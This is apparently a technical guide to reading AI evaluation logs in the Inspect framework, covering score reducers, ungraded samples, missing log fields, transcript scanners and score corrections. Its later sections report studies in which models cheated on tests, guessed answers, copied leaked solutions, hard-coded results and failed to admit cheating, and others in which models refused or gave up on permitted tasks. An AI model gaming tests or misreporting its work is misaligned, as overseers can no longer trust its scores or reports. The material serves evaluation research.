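With agents, even `messages` may differ from what the model received. When a conversation becomes too long for the model, the agent can compact it, for example by summarising the earlier part or deleting old tool results. The complete history can stay in the log while the model works from the shorter version. Suppose an agent reads a warning on turn 5 and acts against it on turn 90. A reader of `messages` might conclude that the agent disregarded the warning, when the warning was no longer in its input. The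 `input` of the model call on turn 90 usually shows whether the warning was still there. The exception is when the provider does the compacting, because the result can be encrypted so that nobody outside the company can read it.

This code prints the input of every call in the attempt, including the grader's:

```python
sample = read_eval_log_sample(
    path, id="password-storage", epoch=3, resolve_attachments=True
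)
for event in sample.events:
    if event.event == "model":
        print(event.role, event.input)
```

Without the option `resolve_attachments=True`, a reader may find a reference to stored text where the prompt should be.

### From 200 scores to one number

Suppose that GPT-6 Luna answers 20 of the 50 questions correctly on all four attempts, ten of them correctly on two attempts, and 20 of them never. Inspect's default reducer is the mean, so the questions in these groups score 1, 0.5 and 0. The accuracy is the average over all 50:

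(20 × 1 + 10 × 0.5 + 20 × 0) / 50 = 25 / 50 = 0.50

Inspect calculates the standard error from how far each question's score is from this average. Forty scores are 0.5 away and ten equal it, so the squared distances add up to 40 × 0.25 = 10. Dividing by 49, one less than the number of questions, gives 0.204. The square root of that is 0.452, and dividing it by the square root of 50 gives a standard error of about 0.064.

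A tester can also turn the reducer off, and Inspect then computes these metrics from all 200 attempts. The accuracy would still be 0.50, but the standard error would fall to about 0.035, making the result look much more precise than it is. Forty of the questions had the same result on all four attempts, so the extra attempts at them add little information about how the model would do on new questions.

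Other reducers change the accuracy itself. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* describes those in this table, and only the score for the ten half-right questions differs between them:

| Reducer in the log | Score of a question with two right answers out of four | Overall result |
|---|---|---|
| `mean` | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| `pass_at_4`, `max` or `at_least_1` | 1 | 0.60 |
| `pass_k_4` or `at_least_4` | 0 | 0.40 |
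| `majority` | Unscored | 0.50, from 40 questions |

The `pass_at_4` result of 0.60 is the share of questions that the model got right at least once, and the `pass_k_4` result of 0.40 is the share that it got right every time. `pass_at_4` may suit a study of whether a model can ever produce a dangerous answer, while `pass_k_4` is more relevant to a company that wants reliable security advice. The names are easy to confuse, but the results here differ by 20 percentage points.

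These two reducers can also estimate success over fewer attempts than the tester ran. If a model is right *c* times in *n* attempts, the formulas are:

- `pass_at_k`: 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)
- `pass_k_k`: C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*, so C(4, 2) is 6. If two of the four answers to a question are right, one of the six pairs contains both right answers and one contains both wrong answers. The chance of at least one success in two attempts is therefore 5/6, and the chance of two successes is 1/6. Over all 50 questions, `pass_at_2` is 0.567 and `pass_k_2` is 0.433.

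The log shows which reducers the tester chose in `eval.config.epochs_reducer`, and each set of results has a `reducer` field. A run can use several reducers, so one log could contain 0.50, 0.60 and 0.40, all under the name "accuracy". The log viewer's list of runs shows only one number per run. By default this is the first metric of the first score, which UK AISI admits is sometimes the wrong one. If a scorer puts its standard error before its accuracy, the list would show 0.064 as the main result of the security test. Testers can prevent this by naming a headline metric, and the log then records both their choice and its value.

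When questions are grouped, the overall accuracy can also depend on whether it is averaged over questions or over groups. If 40 questions are about passwords, with an accuracy of 0.60, and 10 are about cookies, with an accuracy of 0.10, the average over questions is 0.50, but the average of the two groups is 0.35. Inspect can report either average under the label "all", and the metric's parameters should show which one it is.

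Combining attempts also loses details. If the four answers to a question differ, the combined record has no answer or explanation, and its metadata comes only from the first attempt. A reader who wants to know why a model was right only half the time has to open the individual attempts, and the log viewer can show all four together.

### Wrong, unscored and failed attempts

A score of zero can mean several things, and some failures don't count as zero at all. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* sets out what happens in each case:

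| What happened | What the log records | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave a wrong answer | Incorrect | Counts as 0 |
| The answer was in the wrong format | Incorrect, with the reason `invalid_response_format` | Counts as 0 |
| The model refused or gave no answer | Depends on the scorer; reasons include `refusal` and `no_response` | Normally counts as 0 |
| The grader's reply contained no readable grade | Unscored, with the reason `grader_failed` | Left out |
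| The scoring code or a connection failed | An error on the sample | Left out, if the run continues |

Suppose Gemini's replies contained no readable grade on any of the four attempts for five of the 20 questions that GPT-6 Luna never got right. These questions would be unscored instead of wrong. Inspect would divide the same 25 points by 45 instead of 50, so the accuracy would rise from 0.50 to 0.556 even though the model's answers were identical. The standard error would become 0.066. A reader couldn't tell from either figure that a tenth of the test was missing.

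The evidence is in the header, where `scored_samples` is 45 and `unscored_samples` is 5. Using these counts, a reader can work out that accuracy on the full test would be 0.50 if all the ungraded answers were wrong and 30 / 50 = 0.60 if all were right. The missing grades don't change the count of completed attempts, `completed_samples`, which remains at 200 because an attempt without a grade still finishes normally.

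Unscored attempts are harder to notice when they affect only part of a question. Suppose that, for the ten questions the model got right twice, the grader failed only on the two wrong attempts at each. The default reducer ignores unscored attempts, so each of these questions now scores 1 instead of 0.5, and the overall accuracy rises to 0.60. Every question still has a score, so `scored_samples` is 50 and `unscored_samples` is 0. The twenty missing scores are visible only at the level of individual attempts. A grader that tends to fail on confused or rambling answers could produce this pattern unintentionally.

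Errors raise a similar problem, and their effect on the score depends on the tester's settings. UK AISI gives the example of a run with one right answer, one wrong answer, one error and one unreadable grade. Inspect counts only the first two and reports an accuracy of 0.5. If the error happened while the model was working and the tester had turned on `score_on_error`, Inspect would score the unfinished work. If the scorer marked that work wrong, the accuracy would be 1/3.

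Refusals are hard to see in the overall result. Some scorers label them "N" for no answer, but the default reducer turns this into 0 before Inspect computes the accuracy. A model that declines ten questions would therefore get the same score as one that answers all ten incorrectly, and the reader has to check the reasons recorded for the individual attempts to tell them apart.

### What the log leaves out

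As of November 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's reference page lists well over a hundred fields. These still don't cover some things a reviewer might want, either because Inspect has no access to the information or because nobody has defined a field for it.

| Missing information | Closest named fields | Can the tester add it as metadata? |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to a hosted model under the same name | Requested model, model named in each response, start time | Only what the provider discloses |
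| Instructions that a provider adds | Raw request, input token count | Only if the provider publishes them |
| Reasoning that a provider withholds | Summary, "redacted" flag, reasoning token count | No |
| A hash of the dataset | Name, location, number of questions, identifiers | Yes |
| Who ran the test | None | Yes |
| What the test was for | Task description, tags | Yes |

Hosted models run on the provider's computers, so Inspect can record only the model name in its request and what the provider returns. Mistral, for example, retired its Magistral models in 2026 and now redirects requests for them to newer models. A reader can compare the requested name with the model name in each logged response. According to the UK AI Security Institute's changelog, Inspect has also kept the response headers of model calls since version 0.3.280, which helps if the provider identifies the new model there.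 If the provider updates a model without changing its name, the best remaining evidence is the date of the run, which can be checked against the provider's announcements.

Some model substitutions do appear in the log. When safety filters cause a Claude model to decline a request, Anthropic's API can automatically send it to another model if the developer has set this up. UK AISI explains that Inspect then records the model requested, the model that answered and the number of requests involved. The summaries include the total for each sample, so a reviewer can find affected samples quickly.

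Evaluators of Claude Fable 5 had more trouble with another harness, Claude Code, a coding tool that some of them used to run their tests. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's own apps passed flagged prompts on cybersecurity, biology and some other subjects to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event and not in the answer, so evaluators who wanted Fable 5's own results had to search the logs to separate out the tasks that Opus 4.8 had answered.

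The log can't show **hidden prompts** for a similar reason. Even with full recording of raw calls, it shows the request as Inspect sent it, and a provider could add its own instructions afterward. An input token count much larger than the logged messages and tools would explain might hint at a hidden prompt. However, providers also add some tokens for ordinary technical reasons, and the count can't reveal the prompt's wording.

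**Withheld reasoning** is a more visible gap. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that these models use internal reasoning tokens before they respond. Depending on the provider, a log may contain the full text of this reasoning, a summary, or a block marked as redacted. A reader might learn that a model used 3,000 reasoning tokens on a question but be unable to read them. No metadata can restore the text, because the tester never received it. Summaries also call for care, because another model may have written them and they can omit important reasoning.

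**A dataset hash** is a short code computed from a file's contents, and even a small change to the file produces a different code. The log's dataset entry has no field for a hash, so it would look the same if somebody corrected six target answers but left the identifiers alone. A tester can compute a hash with a standard tool and store it as metadata under a name such as `dataset_sha256`. The hash matters more when a tester shares only the header, because a log with full samples lets a reader compare the questions and targets directly with another run's. A hash also helps with agent tests, where the log lists the files that Inspect copied into the isolated machine, but the file names don't show whether the contents have changed.

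**The tester's identity and purpose** have no named fields either. When someone changes a score or a limit, Inspect creates a provenance record with the author's name, but it has no equivalent for the person who started the run. Since October 2026, tasks and samples can have a short description of what the model has to do, such as "answer questions about computer security". This would not cover the reason for the test, such as "check whether this model is ready for release".

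Metadata can easily fill this gap. The security test's metadata already includes `purpose=release-check` and the question writer's name, and the tester could add the names of the organisation and whoever paid for the test. UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations* recommends a similar approach for individual samples, whose metadata can include the prompt version and the reason an attempt ended. Short values are best because the sample summaries cut long ones.

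Free-form metadata lets everyone choose their own field names. One laboratory may write `run_by`, another `operator` and a third `tester`, and a program that searches logs for `run_by` would miss the other two. Inspect also doesn't check what the metadata contains.

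## Checking transcripts before trusting a score

A log can be complete and accurate but still contain a misleading score. Refusals normally count as wrong answers, and an answer that the model found on a website instead of doing the task counts as correct. Someone has to read the transcripts to find the evidence in either case.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, read hundreds of agent logs and compared what they found with other evaluators' reports. Their examples include these:

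| Problem | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Models declined hacking tasks or stopped working on them | Too low |
| Missing tools | Installing missing Python packages improved results on a cybersecurity test by 10 per cent | Too low |
| Faulty grading | A scoring bug made Claude Sonnet 4.5's result on HCAST, a set of software tasks, 16 per cent too low | Too low |
| Leaked answers | Agents that were supposed to research questions online found the test's dataset and copied the answers | Too high |
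| Shortcuts | Agents wrote the expected results into their programs instead of calculating them | Too high |

Some of these problems raise scores and others lower them, so readers can't correct for them by taking a fixed amount off every score. They can also change which of two models looks better. On Terminal-Bench, a test of work on the command line, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below the older GPT-5 Codex. The research lab Transluce reran the test and found a gap of 11.4 points. Its paper *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) reports that the newer model ran out of time in 49 per cent of its attempts and the older one in 29 per cent. The instructions hadn't mentioned a time limit. On tasks where neither model ran out of time, the newer one scored 7 points higher.

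That last comparison makes the leaderboard weak evidence that GPT-5.1 Codex is worse, but it doesn't prove that the model is better overall, because it leaves out the slowest tasks. In an Inspect log, a reader could find similar timeouts in each sample's `limit` field without reading any transcripts, but most of the problems in the table take more work to find.

Other problems don't affect the score. Kirgis and colleagues compare a coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error with one that fails by deleting a whole branch of a project's code. Both score zero, although only the second would be a disaster in a real company.

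### Seven steps for analysing logs

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) describes a procedure for checking transcripts systematically. Its authors work at UK AISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the evaluation nonprofit METR, Meridian Labs and several other organisations. The paper's main example is a test on Cybench, the set of hacking challenges, in which a model did worse than the authors expected.

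1. Define the purpose. The researchers wanted to know whether they could trust the Cybench result. They also wrote down the conditions of the test, such as the 40 tasks, the ten attempts at each and the budget of 2.5 million tokens per attempt.
2. Organise the logs. They removed empty and incomplete runs, checked that each model had the same number of samples for each test, and ended up with 1,247 transcripts from four models.
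3. Read some of them. In several low-scoring attempts, the agent called a necessary step "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few more cases but missed refusals in other words.
4. Narrow the question. "Can I trust this evaluation?" became "Are task failures due to refusals?", which a reviewer can answer from particular passages in a transcript.
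5. Build a *scanner*, an automated check that looks for the chosen behaviour. This one used a language model to sort attempts into four groups: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and complete refusal.
6. Compare the scanner's labels with labels from people.
7. Use the results. The researchers could now run the refused tasks again, for example, or test whether certain tasks provoke more refusals.

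The third step affects all the later ones, though it is tempting to skip. Someone who went straight to a keyword search would have found a few refusals and might have concluded that they were too rare to matter. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading both successes and failures, including successes that took suspiciously few steps and failures that came close to a limit. An unusually quick success may mean the agent found a shortcut.

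Reading transcripts can also reveal faults that nobody was looking for. AgentHarm tests whether agents will carry out harmful requests. Researchers noticed only after its release that error messages showed the test's files were in a folder called "benchmark". An agent that read such a message could work out that the request was part of a test and might behave differently.

The fifth step requires deciding how much of the transcript the scanner reads at once. Models can overlook details in the middle of a long text, so shorter pieces are often safer. For refusals, however, the researchers used whole transcripts, because a model may refuse at first and then do the task. When they tried the scanner on ten transcripts before using it more widely, it sometimes carried on with the hacking challenge instead of grading the agent's attempt, so they rewrote the instructions to make its job clearer.

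### Scanning transcripts with Inspect Scout

Dubois and colleagues built their scanner with Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that Meridian Labs develops with UK AISI. Scout can read Inspect logs and records from several other programs, including Claude Code. Meridian Labs' online guide, *Inspect Scout*, describes two ready-made types of scanner. One searches for words or patterns, which takes little compute and works well for standard error messages such as "command not found". The other asks a language model a question about the transcript.

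This scanner, adapted from an example in the guide, looks for refusals:

```python
from inspect_scout import Scanner, Transcript, llm_scanner, scanner

@scanner(messages="all")
def refusal() -> Scanner[Transcript]:
    return llm_scanner(
        question="Did the assistant refuse to attempt the task?",
        answer="boolean"
    )
```

This command runs it on a folder of logs and compares the answers with a file of human labels:

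```bash
scout scan refusal.py -T ./logs -V refusal_labels.csv \
    --model openai/gpt-5
```

For each transcript, Scout records a yes-or-no answer, an explanation and references to the relevant messages, so a reviewer can go straight to them. It saves these results in a separate folder called "scans". Someone who receives only the Inspect log therefore can't see whether anyone has scanned it or what they found.

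A scanner also needs enough context. In custom scanners, Scout's function for converting messages to text omits system messages by default, and these often contain the task's rules. A scanner that looks for broken rules could therefore miss violations. Kirgis and colleagues found that missing context, such as instructions or outcomes, often prevents a successful analysis.

**Comparing a scanner with people.** Suppose a reviewer reads all 200 attempts in the security test and finds 20 refusals. The scanner flags 24 attempts, and 18 of those are among the reviewer's 20:

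| | Reviewer found a refusal | Reviewer found no refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner flagged it | 18 | 6 |
| Scanner did not flag it | 2 | 174 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged attempts that really are refusals, here 18 / 24 = 0.75. *Recall* is the share of all refusals that the scanner found, 18 / 20 = 0.90. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / 1.65 ≈ 0.82

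Simple accuracy would be a poor measure of the scanner. Its result matches the reviewer's judgement on 192 of the 200 attempts, or 96 per cent, but a scanner that never flagged anything would still match on 90 per cent.

A reviewer who checks only the 24 flagged attempts can calculate precision but not recall, because the two missed refusals are among the other 176. Dubois and colleagues therefore advise checking some unflagged transcripts too.

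Precision also depends on how common the behaviour is. The scanner in the example wrongly flags 6 of 180 attempts without a refusal, or one in 30. In a set of 10,000 attempts with only 100 refusals, it would find about 90 of the refusals but also flag 330 other attempts, so precision would fall to 0.21. A scanner that did well on a balanced set of examples can therefore produce mostly false alarms when it searches for something rare, so people need to check what it flags.

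The scanner that Dubois and colleagues built did much better than the one in this example. On 400 samples, it had an F1 score of 0.998 for detecting refusals and chose the right one of the four labels 99.0 per cent of the time. These figures need some caution, partly because it is unclear which model they describe. The paper names GPT-5 as the scanner's model but attributes the results to Claude Sonnet 4. The human labels also came directly from the researcher, on the grounds that refusals are fairly objective.

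Reviewing the results also led the team to expand the definition of an indirect refusal to include cases where a model gave up and claimed that the task was impossible. The researchers then checked the revised scanner against their validation set again. A scanner can look better on examples that helped shape it than on new ones, so Kirgis and colleagues recommend a final check on transcripts that nobody used during development.

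Nobody yet knows how many transcripts such a check needs. Dubois and colleagues, who list this as an open question, chose a quarter of their dataset, following earlier work at METR. They also advise repeating the check whenever the scanner's model changes, because another model may interpret the same instructions differently.

### Following a long run with Transect

Scanners are useful when a reviewer knows what to look for, but with a very long run, the reviewer may first need to find out what the agents did. On 7 October 2026, UK AISI released Transect, an open-source package built on Inspect Scout that turns a transcript into an interactive report.

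The user describes the task and lists behaviours to identify, such as planning or debugging. A language model labels the parts of the transcript, and the report shows these labels on a timeline with token use and the work of any sub-agents, which are agents that the main one delegates tasks to. A reviewer can click on a label to read the messages it is based on. UK AISI's *Transect* (2026) warns that a model's judgements "can be wrong or misleading", so reviewers need this link to the source.

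Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, demonstrated the package on a test of AI research ability that produced almost 13 million tokens. The agents spent most of their effort on running things and writing up a paper. The researchers found little evidence that the agents spent a sustained period coming up with hypotheses, which good research arguably needs. They might not have learned where the process was weak from a score for the finished paper.

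The flexibility of such tools is also a risk, because two analysts could choose different labels, instructions or judge models and interpret the same run differently. Pilditch and colleagues therefore keep the description of the task in a reusable file, which analysts can apply to every run of the same kind. *Transect* also requires people to keep the transcripts, the selection of runs, the judge's settings, any custom code and the stored results so that others can reproduce the analysis. It doesn't help with small samples, because a detailed account of a single run can't establish what the agent usually does.

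### Refusals in 6,390 transcripts

In October 2025, UK AISI published a study of transcripts from its private set of hacking tasks. Nine models from two unnamed developers had each attempted 71 tasks ten times, for 6,390 attempts in all. Every attempt used the same type of agent in Inspect, with five tools and up to 2.5 million tokens.

The newest model from each developer solved 55 per cent of the tasks at least once, two to four times as many as models from early 2024, which suggested steady progress. But when UK AISI read a sample of failed attempts, it found that some models had refused the tasks. Transcript lengths then showed the extent of the problem in one model, "B4". About 30 per cent of its transcripts were around 800 messages long, and 95 per cent of the model's messages in them were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that".

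B4 usually sent these refusals through the tool for submitting answers, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Each refusal counted as a wrong answer, and the attempt continued because submissions were unlimited. The researchers concluded that they couldn't say whether B4 could solve the tasks it had refused.

Other models had less obvious problems:

- In 31 per cent of B5's transcripts, the developer's system had flagged a violation of its usage policy.
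- Three models often gave up on hard tasks without an outright refusal. On ten tasks that no model solved, 20 to 60 per cent of their messages said that the task was impossible, asked for more information or told the user what to do.
- The same three models used a tool in fewer than 75 per cent of their messages, although the agent was supposed to use one every time.
- Two reasoning models hardly reasoned at all, even though the researchers had set their reasoning effort to "high".

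The evidence for the outright refusals is strong, since it comes from transcript lengths and exact phrases. The figures for giving up are less certain, because GPT-4.1 produced them by reading single messages from a small number of transcripts, and the researchers only spot-checked its labels. They also didn't rerun the tests with the problems fixed, so nobody knows how much the scores would have risen. UK AISI still recommends that evaluators publish the results of such checks with their scores, and its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* encourages others to study their transcripts in the same way.

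### Cheating in government evaluations

CAISI looked for the opposite problem, tasks that models passed without solving them. It defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it works in practice. A model can cheat by gaining access to the solution or by satisfying the automatic grader without doing the intended task.

CAISI used Inspect to build a system for finding cheating in transcripts from its past evaluations, as described in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). Three language models read each transcript, along with the original score, a list of known ways to cheat on that test and information about the intended solution. Each model rated its confidence in any cheating it found from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted cases with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every case in which cheating had led to a success.

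Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (2025), give these results:

| Test | How models passed | Share of logs, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software) | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the grader's tests without properly fixing the fault | 0.2% |
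| CVE-Bench, internal version (known security flaws) | Produced the required effect without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

Most of these rates are too low to change a score much, but averages across models can hide a larger effect on one model. All five cases CAISI found in the third row came from one of the five models, OpenAI's o4-mini. It attempted 498 tasks, so this kind of cheating added about one percentage point to its score. On CVE-Bench, several models found the same weaknesses in particular tasks, which suggests that those tasks needed fixing.

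Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. Every model that CAISI examined on Cybench tried to guess the answer to at least one task, and some did so in most of their attempts. None of the guesses succeeded, so they didn't affect the scores, but they could still matter to someone who wants to know how a model behaves when it is stuck.

On 21 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Its report, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, defines cheating differently from CAISI, as any action outside a task's scope or against its rules that a model takes to reach a goal by a shortcut. The study covered five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and all of them tried to cheat at least some of the time without being instructed to.

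A language model read the records of what each model thought and did. The researchers revised its instructions several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cheating that people had already found. It may still have missed some cases, so the published cheating rates are lower bounds. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a rate of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports 475 runs per model, which would mean the researchers found cheating in about 67 of GPT-5.4's runs.

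CAISI's percentages count only successful cheating, while UK AISI's include failed attempts, and the two studies used different models and tasks. The higher figure therefore doesn't mean that cheating became dozens of times more common after CAISI's search. Within UK AISI's study, more capable models did not consistently cheat more. The researchers think training methods matter a great deal.

UK AISI also tested two easier ways to detect cheating. The first was to ask the models afterwards, but they didn't reliably admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. The second was to read the models' reasoning, which often didn't mention the cheating. Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, rarely produced any reasoning for the action because it decides when to reason. A reviewer who searched only the reasoning in a log would therefore miss many cases that are visible in the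 tool calls.

The institute says its staff read transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results. To the best of its knowledge, none of its published scores include successful cheating, but it acknowledges in the same report that its methods may become less effective as models improve.

### Faulty tasks in τ-Bench Airline

Transcripts can also show that the test is wrong and the model is right. Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, a 50-task test from the company Sierra in which an agent handles customer service for an airline. Another model plays the customer, and the agent has to look up bookings, make changes and follow a written policy.

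The researchers studied results from 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The tests ran on HAL, a harness from Princeton University, and the researchers analyzed the results with Docent, a tool from Transluce. They didn't use Inspect or Inspect Scout, although J.J. Allaire, who created Inspect, is a co-author of the paper.

They first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those on which better models did relatively worse. They then gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the transcripts, the airline's policy and the expected answers, and asked whether each failure was the agent's fault. Finally, they checked the tasks by hand.

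Half of the 50 tasks had errors. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the policy. For example, the answer key might require a cancellation that the policy prohibited, so an agent that followed its instructions would fail. Eight more had ambiguous instructions, and the other eight had errors in the database, a tool or the grading.

The score, which Inspect calls `pass_k_5`, was the average share of tasks that an agent passed in all five attempts. It rose from 20.8 per cent on the full test to 40.0 per cent after the researchers removed the 25 faulty tasks.

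The arithmetic suggests a narrower interpretation than the paper's claim that the test hid half of the agents' capability. The agents consistently passed an average of 10.4 of the original 50 tasks (20.8 per cent) and 10 of the remaining 25 (40.0 per cent). The score nearly doubled because the total was halved while the number of passes barely changed. The faulty tasks were nearly useless for measuring consistent success, but nobody knows how the agents would have done on corrected versions.

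The search was also better at finding errors that lower scores than errors that raise them. It began with tasks that agents failed, and the judges had instructions to consider only failed runs. If a task gave credit for a wrong action, this method could easily have missed the error.

There is some independent support for the list of faulty tasks. After finishing their analysis, Kirgis and colleagues learned that researchers at Amazon AGI had already checked the same test. The table compares their list and those of the two model judges with the manual review by Kirgis and colleagues:

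| Checker | Tasks flagged | Also faulty in the manual review | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon AGI's researchers | 24 | 20 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 0.73 | 0.96 |

The models found nearly all the faulty tasks but also flagged many sound ones. If the researchers had relied on GPT-5 alone, they would have discarded 12 good tasks and kept two bad ones. The two human teams agreed on only 41 of the 50 tasks, so the count of 25 faulty tasks is partly a matter of judgement.

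Kirgis and colleagues also used 13 of the valid tasks to study how agents behaved when customers pressed them to break the rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores on the test, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. An airline that chose between them by score alone would have missed this difference, which could cost it money.

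### Whether log analysis is necessary

Kirgis and colleagues argue that nobody should trust an agent's score without analyzing the logs, and they respond to the main objections. Several of them help build the tools for this analysis. Allaire works on Inspect, and others are at Transluce, Princeton or Apollo Research, which has its own log-analysis tool.

One objection to log analysis is that reviewers wouldn't need to search transcripts for mistakes if developers wrote clear tasks and reliable graders. The paper's response is that no designer can anticipate every shortcut, particularly as agents become more capable and tasks get longer.

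The reply is convincing for shortcuts but less so for many of the errors in τ-Bench, because a careful reviewer could have found a conflict between the policy and an answer key before any agent took the test. Still, the faulty tasks stayed in a widely used test until people looked at what agents did with them. Log analysis and better design also support each other. CVE-Bench's developers have closed several loopholes in a newer version, and CAISI plans to adopt the changes.

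Kirgis and colleagues argue that a test is supposed to predict how an agent will do elsewhere, in response to the view that an agent that succeeds in an unexpected way has still succeeded. An agent that copies a published solution may be good at searching, but its score is weak evidence of how it would handle a fault that nobody has fixed yet. This argument seems right for tests of a specific skill but is weaker when the rules allow any method. Evaluators can avoid much of the dispute by stating the rules in advance.

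A model that reads transcripts can make mistakes, and so can a second model used to check it. The authors think recognising a particular behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out a long task, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be a good judge.

The accuracy of model judges appears to depend on the behaviour they are checking for. They did very well at detecting refusals but much less well at identifying faulty airline tasks, which requires understanding the policy, the customer's request and the database. Deliberate gaming may be even harder to detect. *Hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision*, written by the developers of another transcript-analysis tool, reports that models often failed to flag an agent's cheating if the agent gave a sophisticated justification for it. Model judges are therefore useful for choosing which transcripts people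 should read, but their unchecked labels are weak grounds for changing a published score.

Analysing long transcripts is expensive, and the money could instead pay for more tasks or more attempts. Kirgis and colleagues believe that reading a few logs closely is worth more than additional runs. They also believe it costs less, because a judge reads each transcript only a few times, while an agent has to process its growing conversation at every step.

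Their first point is persuasive. Ten more attempts at a task with a wrong answer key would only measure the wrong thing more precisely. The claim about cost doesn't always hold, because a thorough analysis can cost more than a short run. UK AISI paid about £300 to run ten checks on 90 long transcripts, or roughly £3.30 per transcript. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which introduced HAL, reports 21,730 agent runs for about $40,000, or about $1.84 each. The tasks were different, though, and UK AISI's method was expensive because it sent every message to the model separately for each check.

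Evaluators can reduce the work by starting with simple checks. After reading a sample of failed attempts, UK AISI used the length of B4's transcripts to estimate how often it refused, which requires no language model. Counts of errors, tool calls and samples that reached a limit are just as easy to compute. Evaluators can also read a small random sample. If a problem affects at least 5 per cent of transcripts, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including an example, though the reader still has to recognise it.

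Evaluators can hardly avoid some check of this kind when an agent has tools and internet access. CAISI had to search its transcripts to learn that cheating had barely affected most of its scores. A check is less necessary for a multiple-choice test without tools, because the model has few ways to cheat and a reviewer can find most faults from the questions, answers and scores.

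## Correcting a log and repeating the run

Suppose a reviewer of the security test reads GPT-6 Luna's second attempt at the password question. The model recommended scrypt with a separate salt for each user, and Gemini marked this as incorrect because the target names only Argon2 and bcrypt. Scrypt is a strong algorithm too, and the target gives the other two only as examples, so the grader was wrong. This code corrects the score:

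```python
from inspect_ai.log import (
    ProvenanceData, edit_score, read_eval_log, write_eval_log
)
from inspect_ai.scorer import ScoreEdit

log = read_eval_log("logs/security_advice.eval")

edit_score(
    log=log,
    sample_id="password-storage",
    epoch=2,
    score_name="model_graded_fact",
    edit=ScoreEdit(
        value="C",
        explanation="Salted scrypt is a strong password hash.",
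        provenance=ProvenanceData(
            author="a.jones",
            reason="Grader rejected scrypt because the target omits it",
        ),
    ),
)
write_eval_log(log, "logs/security_advice-corrected.eval")
```

Inspect changes the grade, adds the time to the provenance record and recomputes the metrics. If this was one of the ten questions with two right answers out of four, its score rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the accuracy over all 50 questions rises from 0.500 to 0.505. The change exists only in memory until the last line saves it. Without a new file name, that line would overwrite the original log.

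When someone edits a score, Inspect keeps the old grade in the score's `history`, followed by each edit with its author and reason, and adds an event to the sample's transcript. Any metadata in the edit replaces the metadata the scorer stored, which can include the grader's whole exchange. The UK AI Security Institute notes that the earlier metadata remains in the history, but a program that reads only the current score won't retrieve it.

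A grader that rejected scrypt once may have rejected it in other attempts, so the reviewer should search all 200. Twelve such corrections would raise the accuracy by 12 × 0.25 / 50, or six percentage points. The reviewer should also look for wrong answers that Gemini accepted, because checking only the failures can only raise the score.

If the grader made many errors, it may be better to improve its instructions and rescore the stored answers with `inspect score`. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, describes such rescoring as deterministic, given the stored responses and the configuration. That is true when the scorer is a rule that compares letters, but a model used as the grader, such as Gemini, may grade the same answer differently the second time.

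Logs from strangers need some caution, because whoever wrote a log controls every field in it, including the name of the task file. Before version 0.3.286 (28 October 2026), Inspect could import that file and run its code when someone edited a score. Editing a score now does this only if the user passes `trust_log=True`. Rescoring a log or retrying its run can still execute code named in the log.

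### Invalid samples and review tags

Changing the score doesn't fix a faulty attempt. If an agent's isolated machine lost its network connection halfway through a task, for example, neither "correct" nor "incorrect" would describe what the agent can do. A reviewer can instead invalidate the sample with the function `invalidate_samples`, which stores a provenance record in the sample and sets `invalidated` to true in the log's header. Inspect can then run the sample again as part of an *eval set*, a group of tasks that it runs together and retries automatically.

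The UK AI Security Institute doesn't describe any effect of invalidation on the metrics, so a reader should assume that the accuracy in the header still includes the invalid samples. The function `uninvalidate_samples`, which reverses an invalidation, has no argument for an author or a reason, so a reader may never learn that anyone had doubts about the sample.

Tags can show whether someone has reviewed the log. This edit replaces one tag with another and adds a note on the work behind it:

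```python
review = ProvenanceData(author="a.jones", reason="Read a random sample")
note = MetadataEdit(metadata_set={"transcripts_read": 60})
new_tag = TagsEdit(tags_remove=["needs_qa"], tags_add=["qa_passed"])

log = edit_eval_log(log, edits=[note, new_tag], provenance=review)
```

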